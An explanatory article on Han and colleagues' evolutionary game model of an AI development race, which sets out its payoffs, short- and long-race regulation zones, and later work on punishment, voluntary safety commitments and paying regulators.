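# "To Regulate or Not": Han and colleagues' evolutionary game model of an AI race

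## The question and the game

An AI race is a competition between companies or states in which the first to reach some AI goal gets most of the reward. Safety work, such as testing a system before its release, takes time and money, so a developer who skips it may get there sooner. In *To regulate or not*, The Anh Han, Luís Moniz Pereira, Francisco C. Santos and Tom Lenaerts built a mathematical model of this incentive to skip safety work. The four are computer scientists, Han at Teesside University in England, Pereira and Santos in Lisbon, and Lenaerts in Brussels. They posted a preprint in 2019, and the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published the paper in November 2020.

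Han and colleagues wanted to know when a regulator should step in. Some races may need rules, but in others a rule may change nothing, or may slow down work that the developers would be better off doing fast. They therefore looked for the races in which unregulated competition would select behaviour that lowers the developers' average payoff, because where competition already selects the behaviour with the higher average, regulation has nothing to correct. They call the average payoff "social welfare", though it does not include people outside the race.

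Nobody has the data to settle this by observation. In *A regulation dilemma in Artificial Intelligence development*, a short restatement of the model, Han, Santos and colleagues (2021) note that information about a technology's risk is usually scarce early in its development, when rules would be easiest to introduce. A model can at least show which quantities the answer depends on.

The argument in *To Regulate or Not* does not depend on the race being real. The paper appeals to the Thomas theorem, a principle from sociology which holds that a situation people believe to be real has real consequences. Companies that think they are racing may cut corners even if they have no rivals. The argument does not depend on there being a single race, either. In *AI developers often ignore safety in the pursuit of a breakthrough*, an article for lay readers in The Conversation, members of the team wrote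 of hundreds of races, some to develop digital marketing tools and others to develop military hardware.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman presented an earlier model of an AI race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Each team's score is its skill minus its precautions, the team with the highest score wins, and a disaster is more likely the fewer precautions the winner has taken. They computed the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own, and found that the danger rises with hostility between teams, with more teams (in most cases) and, to their surprise, with knowledge of the teams' capabilities.

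In *Modelling and Influencing the AI Bidding War* (2019), Han, Pereira and Lenaerts objected that this analysis leaves out how teams adapt their strategies over time and how rewards or punishments might change those strategies. The paper set out a research agenda and included a first version of the new game in its supplement. In that version, teams raced to build artificial general intelligence, a system able to do a broad range of intellectual tasks. By 2020 the goal had become supremacy in any one field of application, and they named the game DSAIR, for "domain supremacy through AI race". The project was supported by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that funds research on risks from advanced technology. Its grant page, *Incentives for Safety Agreement Compliance in AI Race* (2023), lists a recommended $224,747 for Han.

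### The rules of the race

Two teams race over a series of development rounds. In every round, each team chooses either SAFE, which means following the safety precautions, or UNSAFE, which means ignoring them.

The teams do not know which round will be the last. After each round, the race continues with probability ω, so a race between safe teams lasts W = 1/(1 − ω) rounds on average. If ω is 0.99, W is 100. A SAFE team moves one step per round and an UNSAFE team moves s steps, where s is greater than 1. If s is 1.5, a team that is always UNSAFE takes about 67 rounds to cover the distance a safe team covers in 100.

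Playing SAFE also costs c per round, while UNSAFE is free. In every round the teams earn a market benefit b from selling intermediate products, which they divide in proportion to their speeds. The first team to finish the race wins a prize B, or the two split it if they finish together.

An UNSAFE team runs two risks. The first is being found out, which happens with probability p_fo in each round. Customers then do not use its products, so it earns nothing in that round, and a rival who has not been found out collects the whole of b. The second is a setback at the end of the race. A team that has been UNSAFE in every round suffers one with probability p_r and loses the prize and all its earlier income.

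The setback risk is proportional to the share of rounds in which the team was UNSAFE. A team that skipped its precautions half the time faces a risk of p_r/2, and one that never skipped them faces none. Han and colleagues considered it natural that a team which ignores safety more often is more likely to end up with a disastrous product, and they chose a linear relationship for simplicity. The setback harms only the team that took the risk, whereas in game-theoretic models of climate change a failure hurts every participant.

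A strategy is a rule for choosing actions over the whole race, and the model has three:

- AS ("always safe") plays SAFE in every round.
- AU ("always unsafe") plays UNSAFE in every round.
- CS ("conditionally safe") starts with SAFE and afterwards copies the rival's previous move.

Han and colleagues added CS to give a careful team some defence against exploitation. It corresponds to tit-for-tat in older work on cooperation, where the threat of retaliation often keeps both sides from defecting.

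### The payoffs

The rules give the following payoffs for one round. Each entry is what the team on the left earns.

| | Rival plays SAFE | Rival plays UNSAFE |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE | b/2 − c | (1 − p_fo) · b/(s + 1) + p_fo · b − c |
| UNSAFE | (1 − p_fo) · sb/(s + 1) | (1 − p_fo²) · b/2 |

The last entry is the payoff to an UNSAFE team that meets another UNSAFE team. The team earns nothing if it is found out. If it escapes detection, it gets b/2 when its rival also escapes and b when its rival is found out. Its expected payoff is therefore (1 − p_fo) × [(1 − p_fo) · b/2 + p_fo · b], which simplifies to the expression in the table.

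If b = 4, c = 1, s = 1.5 and nobody detects unsafe work (p_fo = 0), two SAFE teams earn 1 each. When a SAFE team meets an UNSAFE one, the SAFE team earns 0.6 and the UNSAFE team 2.4. Two UNSAFE teams earn 2 each. Private and common interest therefore do not conflict in a single round. Both teams earn more when both are UNSAFE than when both are SAFE, because they split the same market and save the cost of safety, so safe work can be worthwhile only because of the setback.

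The model uses average payoffs per round for the whole race. The four one-round payoffs are π_SS, π_SU, π_US and π_UU, with the team's own action first and the rival's second. The next table gives the formulas for AS and AU and their values when B = 10,000, W = 100 and p_r = 0.6.

| | Rival plays AS | Rival plays AU |
|---|---|---|
| AS | B/(2W) + π_SS = 50 + 1 = **51** | π_SU = **0.6** |
| AU | (1 − p_r)(sB/W + π_US) = 0.4 × 152.4 = **60.96** | (1 − p_r)(sB/(2W) + π_UU) = 0.4 × 77 = **30.8** |

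Two safe teams tie, and each gets half of a prize worth 100 per round. An unsafe team wins outright against a safe one. It also wins sooner, so the same prize is spread over fewer rounds and comes to 150 per round. The factor 0.4 is its chance of avoiding the setback. The safe team keeps only its small market income, even if the winner has a setback, in which case nobody gets the prize.

Speed raises payoffs even when it gives neither team an advantage. Two unsafe teams tie, just as two safe teams do, but before accounting for a setback, each unsafe team earns 77 per round, compared with 51 for each safe team, because unsafe teams reach the prize in two thirds of the time. Fast development is therefore a good in itself in the model, and a rule that slows everyone down reduces this benefit.

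These numbers form a prisoner's dilemma. A team earns more by being unsafe, whether its rival is safe (60.96 versus 51) or unsafe (30.8 versus 0.6). But when both teams skip the precautions, each earns 30.8 instead of the 51 it would earn if both were safe. The dilemma disappears if the setback risk is low enough, because two unsafe teams then earn more than two safe ones. This is one reason why Han and colleagues consider rewards and punishments harder to apply correctly here than in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma.

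CS helps less than one might expect because it loses to AU. Against AS or another CS team, it plays SAFE throughout and earns 51. Against AU, it plays SAFE once, falls behind, and then matches AU's speed but never catches up. It misses the prize and averages about 1.98 per round from the market, while the AU team earns 60.80, almost as much as it would earn against AS. Han and colleagues had already observed in their first version that reciprocal strategies lose the race because they start by playing SAFE.

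A CS team that meets AU is UNSAFE in nearly every round, but the formula for CS oddly does not reduce its payoff for the setback risk. This is probably because only the winning team can cause a disaster in the 2019 version, and CS always loses to AU.

### Evolutionary game theory

Han and colleagues use evolutionary game theory rather than concluding from the table alone that rational teams will be unsafe. The theory goes back to work by John Maynard Smith and George Price in 1973 on contests between animals. Han (2023) explains in *Evolutionary game theory* that payoff plays the part of biological fitness, and that a strategy's success depends on how common the other strategies are. Development teams with a good strategy attract imitators, much as animals with a good strategy leave more offspring.

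The model has a finite population, typically of 100 teams, each with one of the three strategies. A team's fitness is its average payoff from two-team races against the others. From time to time a team A, with fitness f_A, compares itself with another team B, with fitness f_B, and adopts B's strategy with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−β(f_B − f_A))).

This is the Fermi function, which comes from physics. The number β, the intensity of selection, sets how closely imitation follows success. At β = 0 the team copies the other with probability 0.50, whatever their payoffs. At a very large β it almost always copies a more successful team and almost never a less successful one. The 2019 agenda used β = 0.01, at which a team copies another with probability 0.60 if the other's payoff is 40 points higher and 0.40 if it is 40 points lower.

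A team sometimes switches to a strategy at random. Han and colleagues assume this happens so rarely that each new strategy either takes over the population or dies out before the next switch. At most two strategies are therefore present at any time.

With the payoffs worked out above, if one team in a population of 100 AS teams switches to AU, it earns 60.96 while the others earn about 50.5. At β = 0.01, the chance that AU then spreads to the whole population is about 11 per cent, compared with 1 per cent for a strategy with no advantage. A lone AS team among 99 AU teams earns 0.6 while the others earn about 31, and the chance that AS takes over is less than one in a billion. The bias in each act of copying is small, but it accumulates over a hundred teams, so if the whole population changes strategy, the change is almost certain to be from AS to AU.

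Han and colleagues repeat this calculation for every pair of strategies to get a Markov chain, a system that jumps between states with fixed probabilities. The states are "all AS", "all AU" and "all CS". They then compute the share of time the population spends in each state over the long run and report this share as the frequency of the corresponding strategy.

A simpler test often gives the direction of selection. For each of two strategies, it adds the payoff against itself to the payoff against the other. The strategy with the larger sum is risk-dominant, which means that in a large population it is more likely to replace its rival than to be replaced by it, whatever the intensity of selection. The two payoffs get equal weight because, over a complete takeover, a team meets on average as many opponents of one kind as of the other. In the example, the sum is 30.8 + 60.96 = 91.76 for AU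 and 51 + 0.6 = 51.6 for AS, so selection favours AU. Selection also favours AU over CS, whose sum is 51 + 1.98 = 52.98.

Han and colleagues justify using an evolutionary model by stressing that teams change course during a race and may overestimate or underestimate the risk of disaster. It would be odd to assume perfectly rational players with a correct estimate of p_r in a field where nobody knows p_r. Armstrong and colleagues had already mentioned in a footnote that one could model a dynamic process "rather than rushing straight to the Nash equilibrium".

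The method also gives an answer in cases where equilibrium analysis does not. If the setback risk in the example rises from 0.6 to 0.7, an unsafe team earns 45.72 against a safe rival, less than the 51 it would get by being safe, so two safe teams have no reason to change. Two unsafe teams have no reason to change either, because each earns 23.1 and would get only 0.6 by turning safe alone. Both outcomes are Nash equilibria, and rationality alone does not determine which one occurs. Under the risk-dominance test, AU scores 68.82 and AS still scores 51.6, so a population of imitators drifts towards unsafe work even though every team would earn more than twice as much if all of them were safe.

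## What the model shows about short and long races

Han and colleagues call a race short if the prize per round, B/W, is far larger than b, the market benefit from ordinary sales, and long if it is far smaller. For each kind of race, they compare the behaviour that gives developers the higher average payoff with the behaviour that prevails when developers imitate each other.

### Short races

When the prize is this large, market income and the cost of safety hardly matter, and the payoffs reduce to each team's share of the prize. Two safe teams earn B/(2W) each per round. With that amount as the unit, the payoffs are:

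| | Rival plays AS | Rival plays AU |
|---|---|---|
| AS | 1 | 0 |
| AU | 2s(1 − p_r) | s(1 − p_r) |

Two safe teams earn more than two unsafe ones if 1 > s(1 − p_r), or equivalently p_r > 1 − 1/s. The risk-dominance test compares the sums of the two strategies' rows in the payoff matrix. By this test, selection favours AS over AU if 1 > 3s(1 − p_r), or p_r > 1 − 1/(3s). CS has the same threshold as AS because it also loses the prize to AU.

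If s is 1.5, the two thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78. (With market income and safety costs included, a race with W = 100 and no detection gives 0.34 and 0.78, so little is lost by leaving them out.) They divide short races into three zones:

| Zone | Setback risk at s = 1.5 | Higher average payoff | Competition selects | Effect of requiring safe work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Innovation | below 0.33 | unsafe | unsafe | lowers payoffs |
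| Dilemma | 0.33 to 0.78 | safe | unsafe | raises payoffs |
| Compliance | above 0.78 | safe | safe | little or none |

The example with p_r = 0.6 is in the dilemma zone, where a rule that made both teams safe would raise each team's payoff from 30.8 to 51. If p_r were 0.1, two unsafe teams would earn 69.3 each, and the same rule would lower each payoff by about a quarter. Han and colleagues found the highest social welfare in races with low risk and high speed, so a misplaced safety rule reduces welfare most there.

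Han and colleagues see some use for incentives outside the dilemma zone. If teams are unsure what benefits them most and do not closely copy successful teams, encouragement can help them settle sooner on the better behaviour, which is caution in the compliance zone and risk-taking in the innovation zone.

A regulator would need to know how much faster cutting corners makes a team (s), as well as the risk of a setback (p_r). If cutting corners tripled a team's speed, the risk thresholds would be 0.67 and 0.89. A race with a setback risk of 0.5 would then be in the innovation zone, although at s = 1.5 it is in the dilemma zone.

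### Two kinds of dilemma

The same payoffs give a further threshold, which Han and colleagues do not include in their analysis. A team with a safe rival gains by turning unsafe if 2s(1 − p_r) is greater than 1, that is, if p_r is below 1 − 1/(2s), or 0.67 at s = 1.5. The race is therefore a prisoner's dilemma when p_r is between 0.33 and 0.67. A safety rule would have to stay in force throughout, because each team could always gain by breaking it.

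When the setback risk is above 0.67, mutual safety is also a Nash equilibrium, as in the earlier example with a risk of 0.7, so the teams only have to coordinate on it. A temporary rule might be enough to get them to do so, although at risks up to 0.78 a population of imitators would tend to drift back to unsafe behavior.

Even far into the compliance zone, it remains an equilibrium for both teams to be unsafe. If p_r is 0.9, two unsafe teams earn 7.7 each per round, but a team that switched to safe alone would earn 0.6. The conclusion that such races need no regulation therefore depends on imitation leading teams to the safe equilibrium instead of the unsafe one.

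In a population of 100 teams that are all unsafe, with p_r at 0.9, AS becomes more profitable than AU only after about 18 teams have adopted it. Until then, it can spread only if teams happen to copy a less successful rival. At β = 0.1, the intensity of selection in most of the paper's charts, a lone AS team has about one chance in 6,600 of converting the population, and a lone CS team about one in 900. These odds are also not from the paper. Han and colleagues report how often the population is safe in the long run, which is almost always, because the reverse change is much rarer still. But an industry that starts unsafe could stay unsafe for a long time, and a regulator might reasonably not want to wait.

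### Long races

In their long-race example, Han and colleagues keep the prize at 10,000 but set W to a million rounds. The prize is then worth 0.01 per round, while the market is still worth 4, so teams compete for sales and being first hardly matters.

Speed drops out of the comparison between two safe teams and two unsafe ones, because two equally fast teams split the market evenly however fast they are. Safe work is collectively better if p_r is above

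1 − (b − 2c) / (b(1 − p_fo²)).

In a race of a million rounds, detection matters most, as speed did in short races, because it reduces the income from unsafe work in every round.

Suppose first that nobody detects unsafe work. With b = 4 and c = 1, two safe teams earn 1 each and two unsafe teams earn 2(1 − p_r) each, so unsafe work is collectively better when p_r is below 0.5. CS earns 1 against itself and about 2 against AU, because it matches AU's pace from the second round on. AU earns about 2(1 − p_r) against either. CS is therefore risk-dominant, and selection favours it over AU, when 1 + 2 > 4(1 − p_r), or p_r is above 0.25. Between 0.25 and 0.5, selection favours CS even though unsafe work is collectively better.

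When p_r is between 0.25 and 0.5, competition selects too much caution, the reverse of the dilemma in short races. At p_r = 0.3, for example, two unsafe teams would earn 1.4 each, but CS teams play safe with each other and earn 1 each. Han and colleagues conclude that policy should promote risk-taking in such races.

This result depends on the formula for CS leaving out the setback risk, so that CS earns 2 against AU while AU earns 2(1 − p_r). If CS bore the same risk as AU, it would be risk-dominant only when p_r is above 0.5, which is also when safe work becomes collectively better, so there would be no dilemma. AS cannot replace CS here because, without detection, it beats AU only when p_r is above 0.64.

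With some detection, the reversal no longer depends on CS. If p_fo is 0.5, a safe team earns 1.8 per round against an unsafe one, because it has the whole market half of the time. AS is then risk-dominant over AU at any setback risk. But two unsafe teams would still earn more than two safe ones if p_r were below 0.33. At p_r = 0.1, competition selects safe work, with a payoff of 1, whereas without detection it would select unsafe work, with a payoff of 1.8. This is why Han and colleagues suggest that less monitoring can raise welfare in a long race. Very strong monitoring also removes the dilemma, because above a detection probability of about 0.71 unsafe work is collectively worse even without setbacks. However, developers then end up with lower payoffs than they could have had.

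The suggestion holds only for welfare as the model defines it. When customers find out about both teams, nobody sells anything in that round, and the model counts this as a loss without counting any benefit to customers who have avoided a dangerous product. The gain from 1 to 1.8 per round is also small compared with the loss of about 20 per round in the short-race dilemma at p_r = 0.6.

The length of a race can reverse the advice at the same level of risk. In the model, at p_r = 0.4 and s = 1.5, restraint is better in a short race, and more risk-taking is better in a long race without detection. Han and colleagues therefore advise policymakers to establish the time-scale of a race, as well as its risks, before they choose rules for it. The EU's AI Act, in force since 2024 and amended in 2026, does not appear to take the time-scale into account. It regulates AI systems by their risks and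 general-purpose models by their capabilities, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). To apply the advice, a regulator would only have to judge whether the prize is near or far, but people who follow AI disagree about that.

### More racers and shared setbacks

Han and colleagues repeated the analysis for races between N teams. In a short race, the lower threshold stays at 1 − 1/s, because a larger group divides the prize into smaller shares whether it is safe or unsafe. The upper threshold rises to

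1 − 1/(N · H_N · s), where H_N = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N.

A safe team now gets a share of the prize only if all its rivals are safe too, and a larger group is more likely to include at least one unsafe team. With five racers and s = 1.5, the threshold is 0.94 instead of 0.78. It approaches 1 as N grows, so the compliance zone shrinks towards zero and regulation becomes useful over a wider range of risks.

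In a long race, adding competitors strengthens the case for taking risks. The teams share a market of fixed value b, but each pays the full cost c of working safely. With b = 6, c = 1 and no detection, unsafe work is collectively better for two teams if the risk of a setback is below 0.33, and for five teams if it is below 0.83. If N teams all work safely and N·c exceeds b, the group loses money in every round. The effect of adding competitors follows from holding the market fixed, and it would be weaker in an industry where new entrants bring in new customers.

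The paper also models setbacks that spread from an unsafe team to its safe rival, which then loses a fraction γ of its own payoff, from nothing (γ = 0) to everything (γ = 1). Short races barely change, because a safe team that has lost the race has almost no payoff left to lose. In long races, safe strategies become less attractive and AU becomes more attractive. At γ = 1, the threshold at which CS beats AU rises to equal the one at which safe work is collectively better, and the dilemma zone disappears. Han and colleagues count this as an improvement because it lets more profitable innovation go ahead.

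The extension covers only part of what "collective risk" suggests, because two unsafe teams that race each other still can't be hurt by each other's disasters. Each escapes with probability 1 − p_r. If either disaster ruined both teams, and the two were independent, each team would keep its gains with probability (1 − p_r)². By this calculation, which is again not in the paper, safe work would be collectively better in a short race once the setback risk reached 0.18, rather than 0.33.

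In a last variation, a team caught cutting corners loses its market income for many rounds. Short races again do not change, because the penalty does not affect the prize. In a long race, the penalty has the same effect as making detection certain.

### The assumptions behind the zones

The paper's warning against over-regulation rests on the innovation zone, which is also the part of the results most sensitive to the assumptions. One assumption is that welfare includes only the developers. Han and colleagues acknowledge that a disaster may affect society as a whole and say that spreading the damage does not alter their main results, but they tested only damage to the rival. If each setback did outsiders harm equal to ten times what a safe team earns, and welfare included that harm, the innovation zone at s = 1.5 would end at a setback risk of about 0.04. Outsiders may also benefit from getting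 a technology early, which would raise that limit. Han and colleagues do not estimate either effect.

The innovation zone also exists only because payoffs are averaged per round, which rewards finishing sooner. Averaging makes more sense if the winners can go straight on to another race than if the prize can be won only once. If total payoffs counted instead, two unsafe teams in a short race would each get the same B/2 as two safe ones, minus their losses from setbacks. Safe work would then be collectively better at any setback risk above zero, so the innovation zone would disappear and the dilemma zone would run from 0 to 0.67.

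In the model, a team can gain speed only by cutting corners. Real developers also differ in talent, money and computing power. An earlier model by Armstrong and colleagues included differences in skill. A leader who is well ahead may be able to take precautions that a close competitor cannot. DSAIR has no such leaders, since all teams that make the same choice move at the same speed.

The model also assumes that safe work never fails, which overstates the benefit of precautions. If a tenth of safe projects failed, the innovation zone at s = 1.5 would extend to 0.40 instead of 0.33. Unlike the previous corrections, this one favours risk-taking.

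Han and colleagues present the game as a baseline that others can extend with such features, and they name some omissions themselves. If unsafe work were discovered, the damage to trust might delay the whole field, which would make W larger. A goal such as artificial general intelligence might also require the results of several races, each with its own time-scale. These are fair replies to the charge that the model is too simple, but a policymaker who took the thresholds of 0.33 or 0.78 literally would still be misreading the paper.

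### When a disaster strikes everyone

For advanced AI, the most important assumption in DSAIR is that a team's recklessness sets back only that team. This is why a high enough risk makes teams careful in the model. Several economists have since modelled races in which one developer's failure ruins every developer.

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, a 2026 working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a firm's chance of reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, while safety lowers the probability of "doom" but delays AGI's arrival. With more firms in the market, each puts a larger share of its resources into speed, and the risk of doom rises. This agrees with DSAIR's result for short races with many teams.

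Their model also has a critical number of firms, below which a firm can expect to gain from achieving artificial general intelligence. Above that number, the expected value of achieving it is negative, but the firms race anyway. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she teaches, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. A safe team in DSAIR is at least partly protected from its rival's setback, and in the basic version loses nothing from it. Firms in their model get no protection from abstaining, so a high risk alone won't necessarily make them cautious.

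The policy conclusions differ accordingly. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that mergers, binding commitments to go slowly and a cautious public competitor can each improve welfare in some conditions. Limits on resources such as computing power have mixed effects, because extra resources for each firm lower the risk of doom when there are few firms and raise it when there are many. DSAIR cannot produce this result because its teams choose only whether to be safe, not how much to spend on safety.

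*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes the underlying logic explicit. In it, a catastrophe that hits both rivals cancels out when each compares moving first with moving second, so each acts on the fear of being second.

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models players who push a dangerous activity towards an unknown threshold, beyond which the survival of all of them is at risk. Competition between at least two players creates the danger, but adding more competitors makes the players less reckless. The effect of extra racers therefore depends on how a model represents the danger, so DSAIR's result for many teams does not apply to all races.

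Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, also reach a less bleak conclusion for some conditions. In their model, two firms advance a technology until they choose to stop for good, and the danger ends only when both have stopped. If the risk is low compared with the profits, each firm continues whatever its rival does, but if the risk is high, each wants to stop only if the other stops too. The high-risk case resembles the coordination problem in DSAIR above a setback risk of 0.67. It also fits statements made in January 2026 by the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, who both favoured slowing down if their competitors did the same.

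In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the outcome depends on how quickly each firm can see that the other has stopped. If they see it at once, every equilibrium ends the race at a bounded level of technology, provided that the risk eventually outweighs the profit from going further. If they find out very slowly, there are equilibria in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. Faster monitoring does not always help, because it can also tempt a firm to wait for proof that its rival has stopped. Still, monitoring makes a mutual stop possible in this model, whereas in DSAIR's long races it mainly takes income away from developers.

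## Later models: punishment, rewards, commitments and networks

A regulator seldom knows which zone a race is in while rules are still easy to introduce, a problem called the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge described in 1980. Since 2021, Han and co-authors have looked for measures that depend less on knowing the zone. Each study extends DSAIR, and most results concern short races.

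### Punishment and rewards

In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2021) added two strategies that play SAFE in every round and can change a rival's speed. A punisher slows a rival that was UNSAFE in the previous round, and a rewarder speeds up a rival that was SAFE. Each gives up s_α of its own speed to change the rival's by s_β. Punishment could mean reporting misconduct to the authorities or the press, or refusing to collaborate. A reward could be shared knowledge or staff.

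In an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, punishment promotes cooperation only if it hurts the offender much more than the punisher. In a short race, it can work even if both lose the same amount of speed. Suppose a punisher brings an unsafe rival to a standstill and stops moving itself. The race never ends, so neither team gets the prize. In the running example, with a setback risk of 0.6, an unsafe team earns 30.8 against another unsafe team and nothing against a punisher. A punisher earns 51 against another punisher and loses 1, the cost of safety, against an unsafe team. Punishers are therefore risk-dominant, because their two payoffs add up to 50 and those of unsafe teams add up to 30.8. Punishment this strong makes punishers risk-dominant throughout the dilemma zone.

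A milder punishment, after which the unsafe team still wins but later, lets punishers beat AU if p_r is above

1 − 1/(s + 2W/r),

where r is the number of rounds the slowed team needs to finish. If s is 1.5 and each side loses three quarters of that speed, r is about 264 instead of 67, and the threshold falls from 0.78 to 0.56. This result depends on averaging payoffs per round. The unsafe team still collects the whole prize, so if total payoffs counted, the delay would hardly hurt it.

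Punishment does harm when it slows the punisher a little and the unsafe rival a lot. A punisher that gives up 0.3 of its speed to take 1 from an unsafe rival continues at 0.7, while the rival continues at 0.5. The punisher then wins the race, and it cannot have a setback because it has always been safe. By the model's formulas, it earns about 72 per round from such a race, enough to make it risk-dominant over AU even when the setback risk is zero. At a risk of 0.1, punishers can therefore replace unsafe teams that were earning 69.3 each, although punishers earn only 51 when they race each other.

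Safe work becomes common in the innovation zone, where unsafe work would have given developers a higher average payoff. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation. Safe work does not become universal, because punishers with nobody to punish earn the same as AS teams, so the population can drift from punishers to AS, and AU can then invade. As elsewhere in the model, only the developers' losses count.

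Rewards work differently because they do nothing to an unsafe team. They raise what two rewarders earn from each other, since each moves at speed 1 + s_β − s_α. In a short race, rewarders beat AU if p_r is above

1 − (1 + s_β − s_α)/(3s).

At s = 1.5, this threshold is at least the old 0.78 if teams give others no more speed than they lose themselves. With s_α = 1.5 and s_β = 3, it falls to 0.44.

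Rewarders still remain rare, because AS teams accept the extra speed and give none back. An AS team that meets a rewarder wins the whole prize, so AS soon replaces rewarders. The population then cycles from AU to rewarders to AS and back to AU. Han and colleagues describe rewarders as a catalyst for safe behaviour, since they replace unsafe teams and AS then replaces them. In the innovation zone, the shift from AS back to AU is strong, so the population returns to unsafe work and rewards cause no over-regulation.

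Rewards usually achieve less in the dilemma zone, however. Punishment did at least as well there, except when giving a reward slowed the giver a lot and sped up the recipient much more. The example above meets that demanding condition. Each team gives up 1.5 units of speed, more than a safe team has to begin with, and its rival gains twice as much. Two rewarders then move at 2.5, faster than two unsafe teams at 1.5, so assuming such large rewards in effect removes the advantage of cutting corners. Sharing a finished safety tool might speed up the recipient by twice as much as it slows the giver, but lending engineers probably would not.

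When Han and colleagues put punishers and rewarders in the same population, the result resembled punishment alone, because punishers also take rewards without giving any. Teams left to themselves are thus more likely to end up punishing than rewarding. Han and colleagues recommend rewards where the risk is unknown and sanctions where it is known to be high, as with new aircraft or medical products. This advice is sensible, but it leaves a regulator who doesn't know the risk with rewards, the weaker instrument.

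### Voluntary commitments

One way around the trade-off is to punish only those teams that promised to be safe. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, which *Technology in Society* published in 2022, let two teams make a pledge before they race. The pledge holds only if both agree to it, and making it may carry a small cost per round. A team that refuses may be as unsafe as it likes without any sanction. There are five strategies:

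- AS-in pledges and is safe if the rival pledges too, but otherwise unsafe. It never punishes.
- AS-out refuses to pledge but is always safe.
- AU-in pledges and then breaks its promise.
- AU-out refuses openly and is always unsafe.
- PS behaves like AS-in but also punishes a rival that breaks a pledge.

With peer enforcement, PS teams slow down cheats but also slow themselves down. With institutional enforcement, an outside body such as the European Union slows down the cheats instead, and the model no longer includes the PS strategy.

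Under peer enforcement, open refusers prevailed in the innovation zone, punishers in the lower part of the dilemma zone, and AS-out at higher risks. So competition selected unsafe work where the developers gained from it and mostly safe work elsewhere, although neither the teams nor the enforcer was told which zone they were in.

The payoffs explain the switch from refusers to punishers. A PS team that meets a refuser has no pledge to keep, so it is unsafe too, and both earn the same. The outcome therefore depends on how each does against its own kind. At a setback risk of 0.6, two PS teams earn 51 each, minus the cost of pledging, and two refusers earn 30.8. At a risk of 0.1, the refusers earn 69.3 and win. If the cost of pledging is negligible, the switch comes at p_r = 1 − 1/s, which is also the point at which safe work becomes collectively better. Without pledges the threshold is 0.78,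 because an AS team loses everything to an unsafe rival. Pledges lower it to 0.33 by letting safe teams be unsafe towards anyone who refuses to pledge, and safety in the dilemma zone depends on their readiness to do so.

The paper says that commitments lead to beneficial outcomes in "all scenarios envisageable" in a short race, which is too strong even for the model. If a punisher loses as much speed as the cheat (s_α = s_β = 1), the threshold between PS and AU-in is 0.60 under the formula for mild punishment. Below it, cheats have the advantage over punishers, and Han and colleagues found that cheats survived when punishment was inefficient. In the dilemma zone, institutional enforcement also gave weaker results when it slowed cheats by 0.5, to the speed of a safe team, than when it slowed them by 1.

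The model also assumes that the enforcer detects every violation. A pledge to test a system thoroughly is hard to check from outside, and sanctions are weaker when some violations go undetected. The model covers pledges between pairs of teams, so its results do not automatically extend to races with many teams. Han and colleagues expect the same qualitative results in larger groups but leave commitments among many players to future work.

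With perfect enforcement, the regulator no longer needs to learn the risk, but developers still do. They move towards safe work only because they see unsafe teams doing badly and stop copying them. This is plausible for products that fail often and whose makers survive, but much less so for a disaster that happens once.

Commitments could also apply to the prize. Under the Windfall Clause, a 2020 proposal, companies would promise in advance to share extraordinary profits with society. Han and colleagues argue that safety pledges are legally simpler, since ordinary contracts can enforce them. A windfall clause would do little for safety in DSAIR, because the thresholds for short races do not depend on the size of the prize as long as it stays large. According to *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), existing models of AI development concentrate on winner-takes-all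 races like DSAIR's, although joint safety testing and shared benchmarks could make cooperation more attractive than racing.

### Paying the overseers

If pledges and rules depend on enforcement, someone has to pay for good inspectors. In 2019 Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield proposed "regulatory markets", in which a government sets safety targets and companies must hire a licensed private regulator to show that they meet those targets. In *Both eyes open* (2023), Bova, Di Stefano and Han asked how a government should pay these regulators if it cannot tell good ones from bad. The journal version (2024) applies the same model to auditors.

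An overseer in the model is either thorough or cursory. A thorough one detects unsafe work with probability 0.6 but earns 1 less than a cursory one, which detects nothing. Companies see which kind they have before deciding how to behave. Besides AS and AU, they can choose to be safe only under a thorough overseer. The enforcer slows any company caught working unsafely to half the speed of a safe one.

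Bova and colleagues considered three ways for the government to pay. A flat payment goes to every overseer. A bounty goes only to an overseer that catches an unsafe company. Under the third scheme, which they call "vigilant incentives", every overseer is paid, but the government takes the money back if it finds that the overseer missed a violation. With a payment of 1.2, the formulas give these net earnings, for a thorough overseer first and a cursory one second:

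| Companies are | Flat payment | Bounty | Vigilant incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| safe only under a thorough overseer | 0.2 / 1.2 | −1 / 0 | **0.2 / 0** |
| always unsafe | 0.2 / 1.2 | −0.28 / 0 | −0.57 / 0 |
| always safe | 0.2 / 1.2 | −1 / 0 | 0.2 / 1.2 |

Flat payments to overseers fail because cursory work is always cheaper. Bounties also fail, even though they look efficient because the government pays only for results. Once a thorough overseer has deterred companies from violations, it earns no bounties and cannot recover the cost of its tools. A larger bounty does not help, because there are still no violations to catch. In the simulations, overseers gave up on quality and companies in the dilemma zone stayed unsafe.

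The vigilant incentive pays overseers for deterring unsafe work. A thorough overseer keeps its payment when nothing goes wrong, while a cursory one loses it because companies take advantage of the weak oversight. The payment only has to exceed the extra cost of thorough work, which is 1 here. As the bottom row of the table indicates, the incentive does not make every overseer thorough. If companies happen to become safe regardless of who oversees them, cursory overseers earn more, so oversight becomes less thorough and unsafe work returns.

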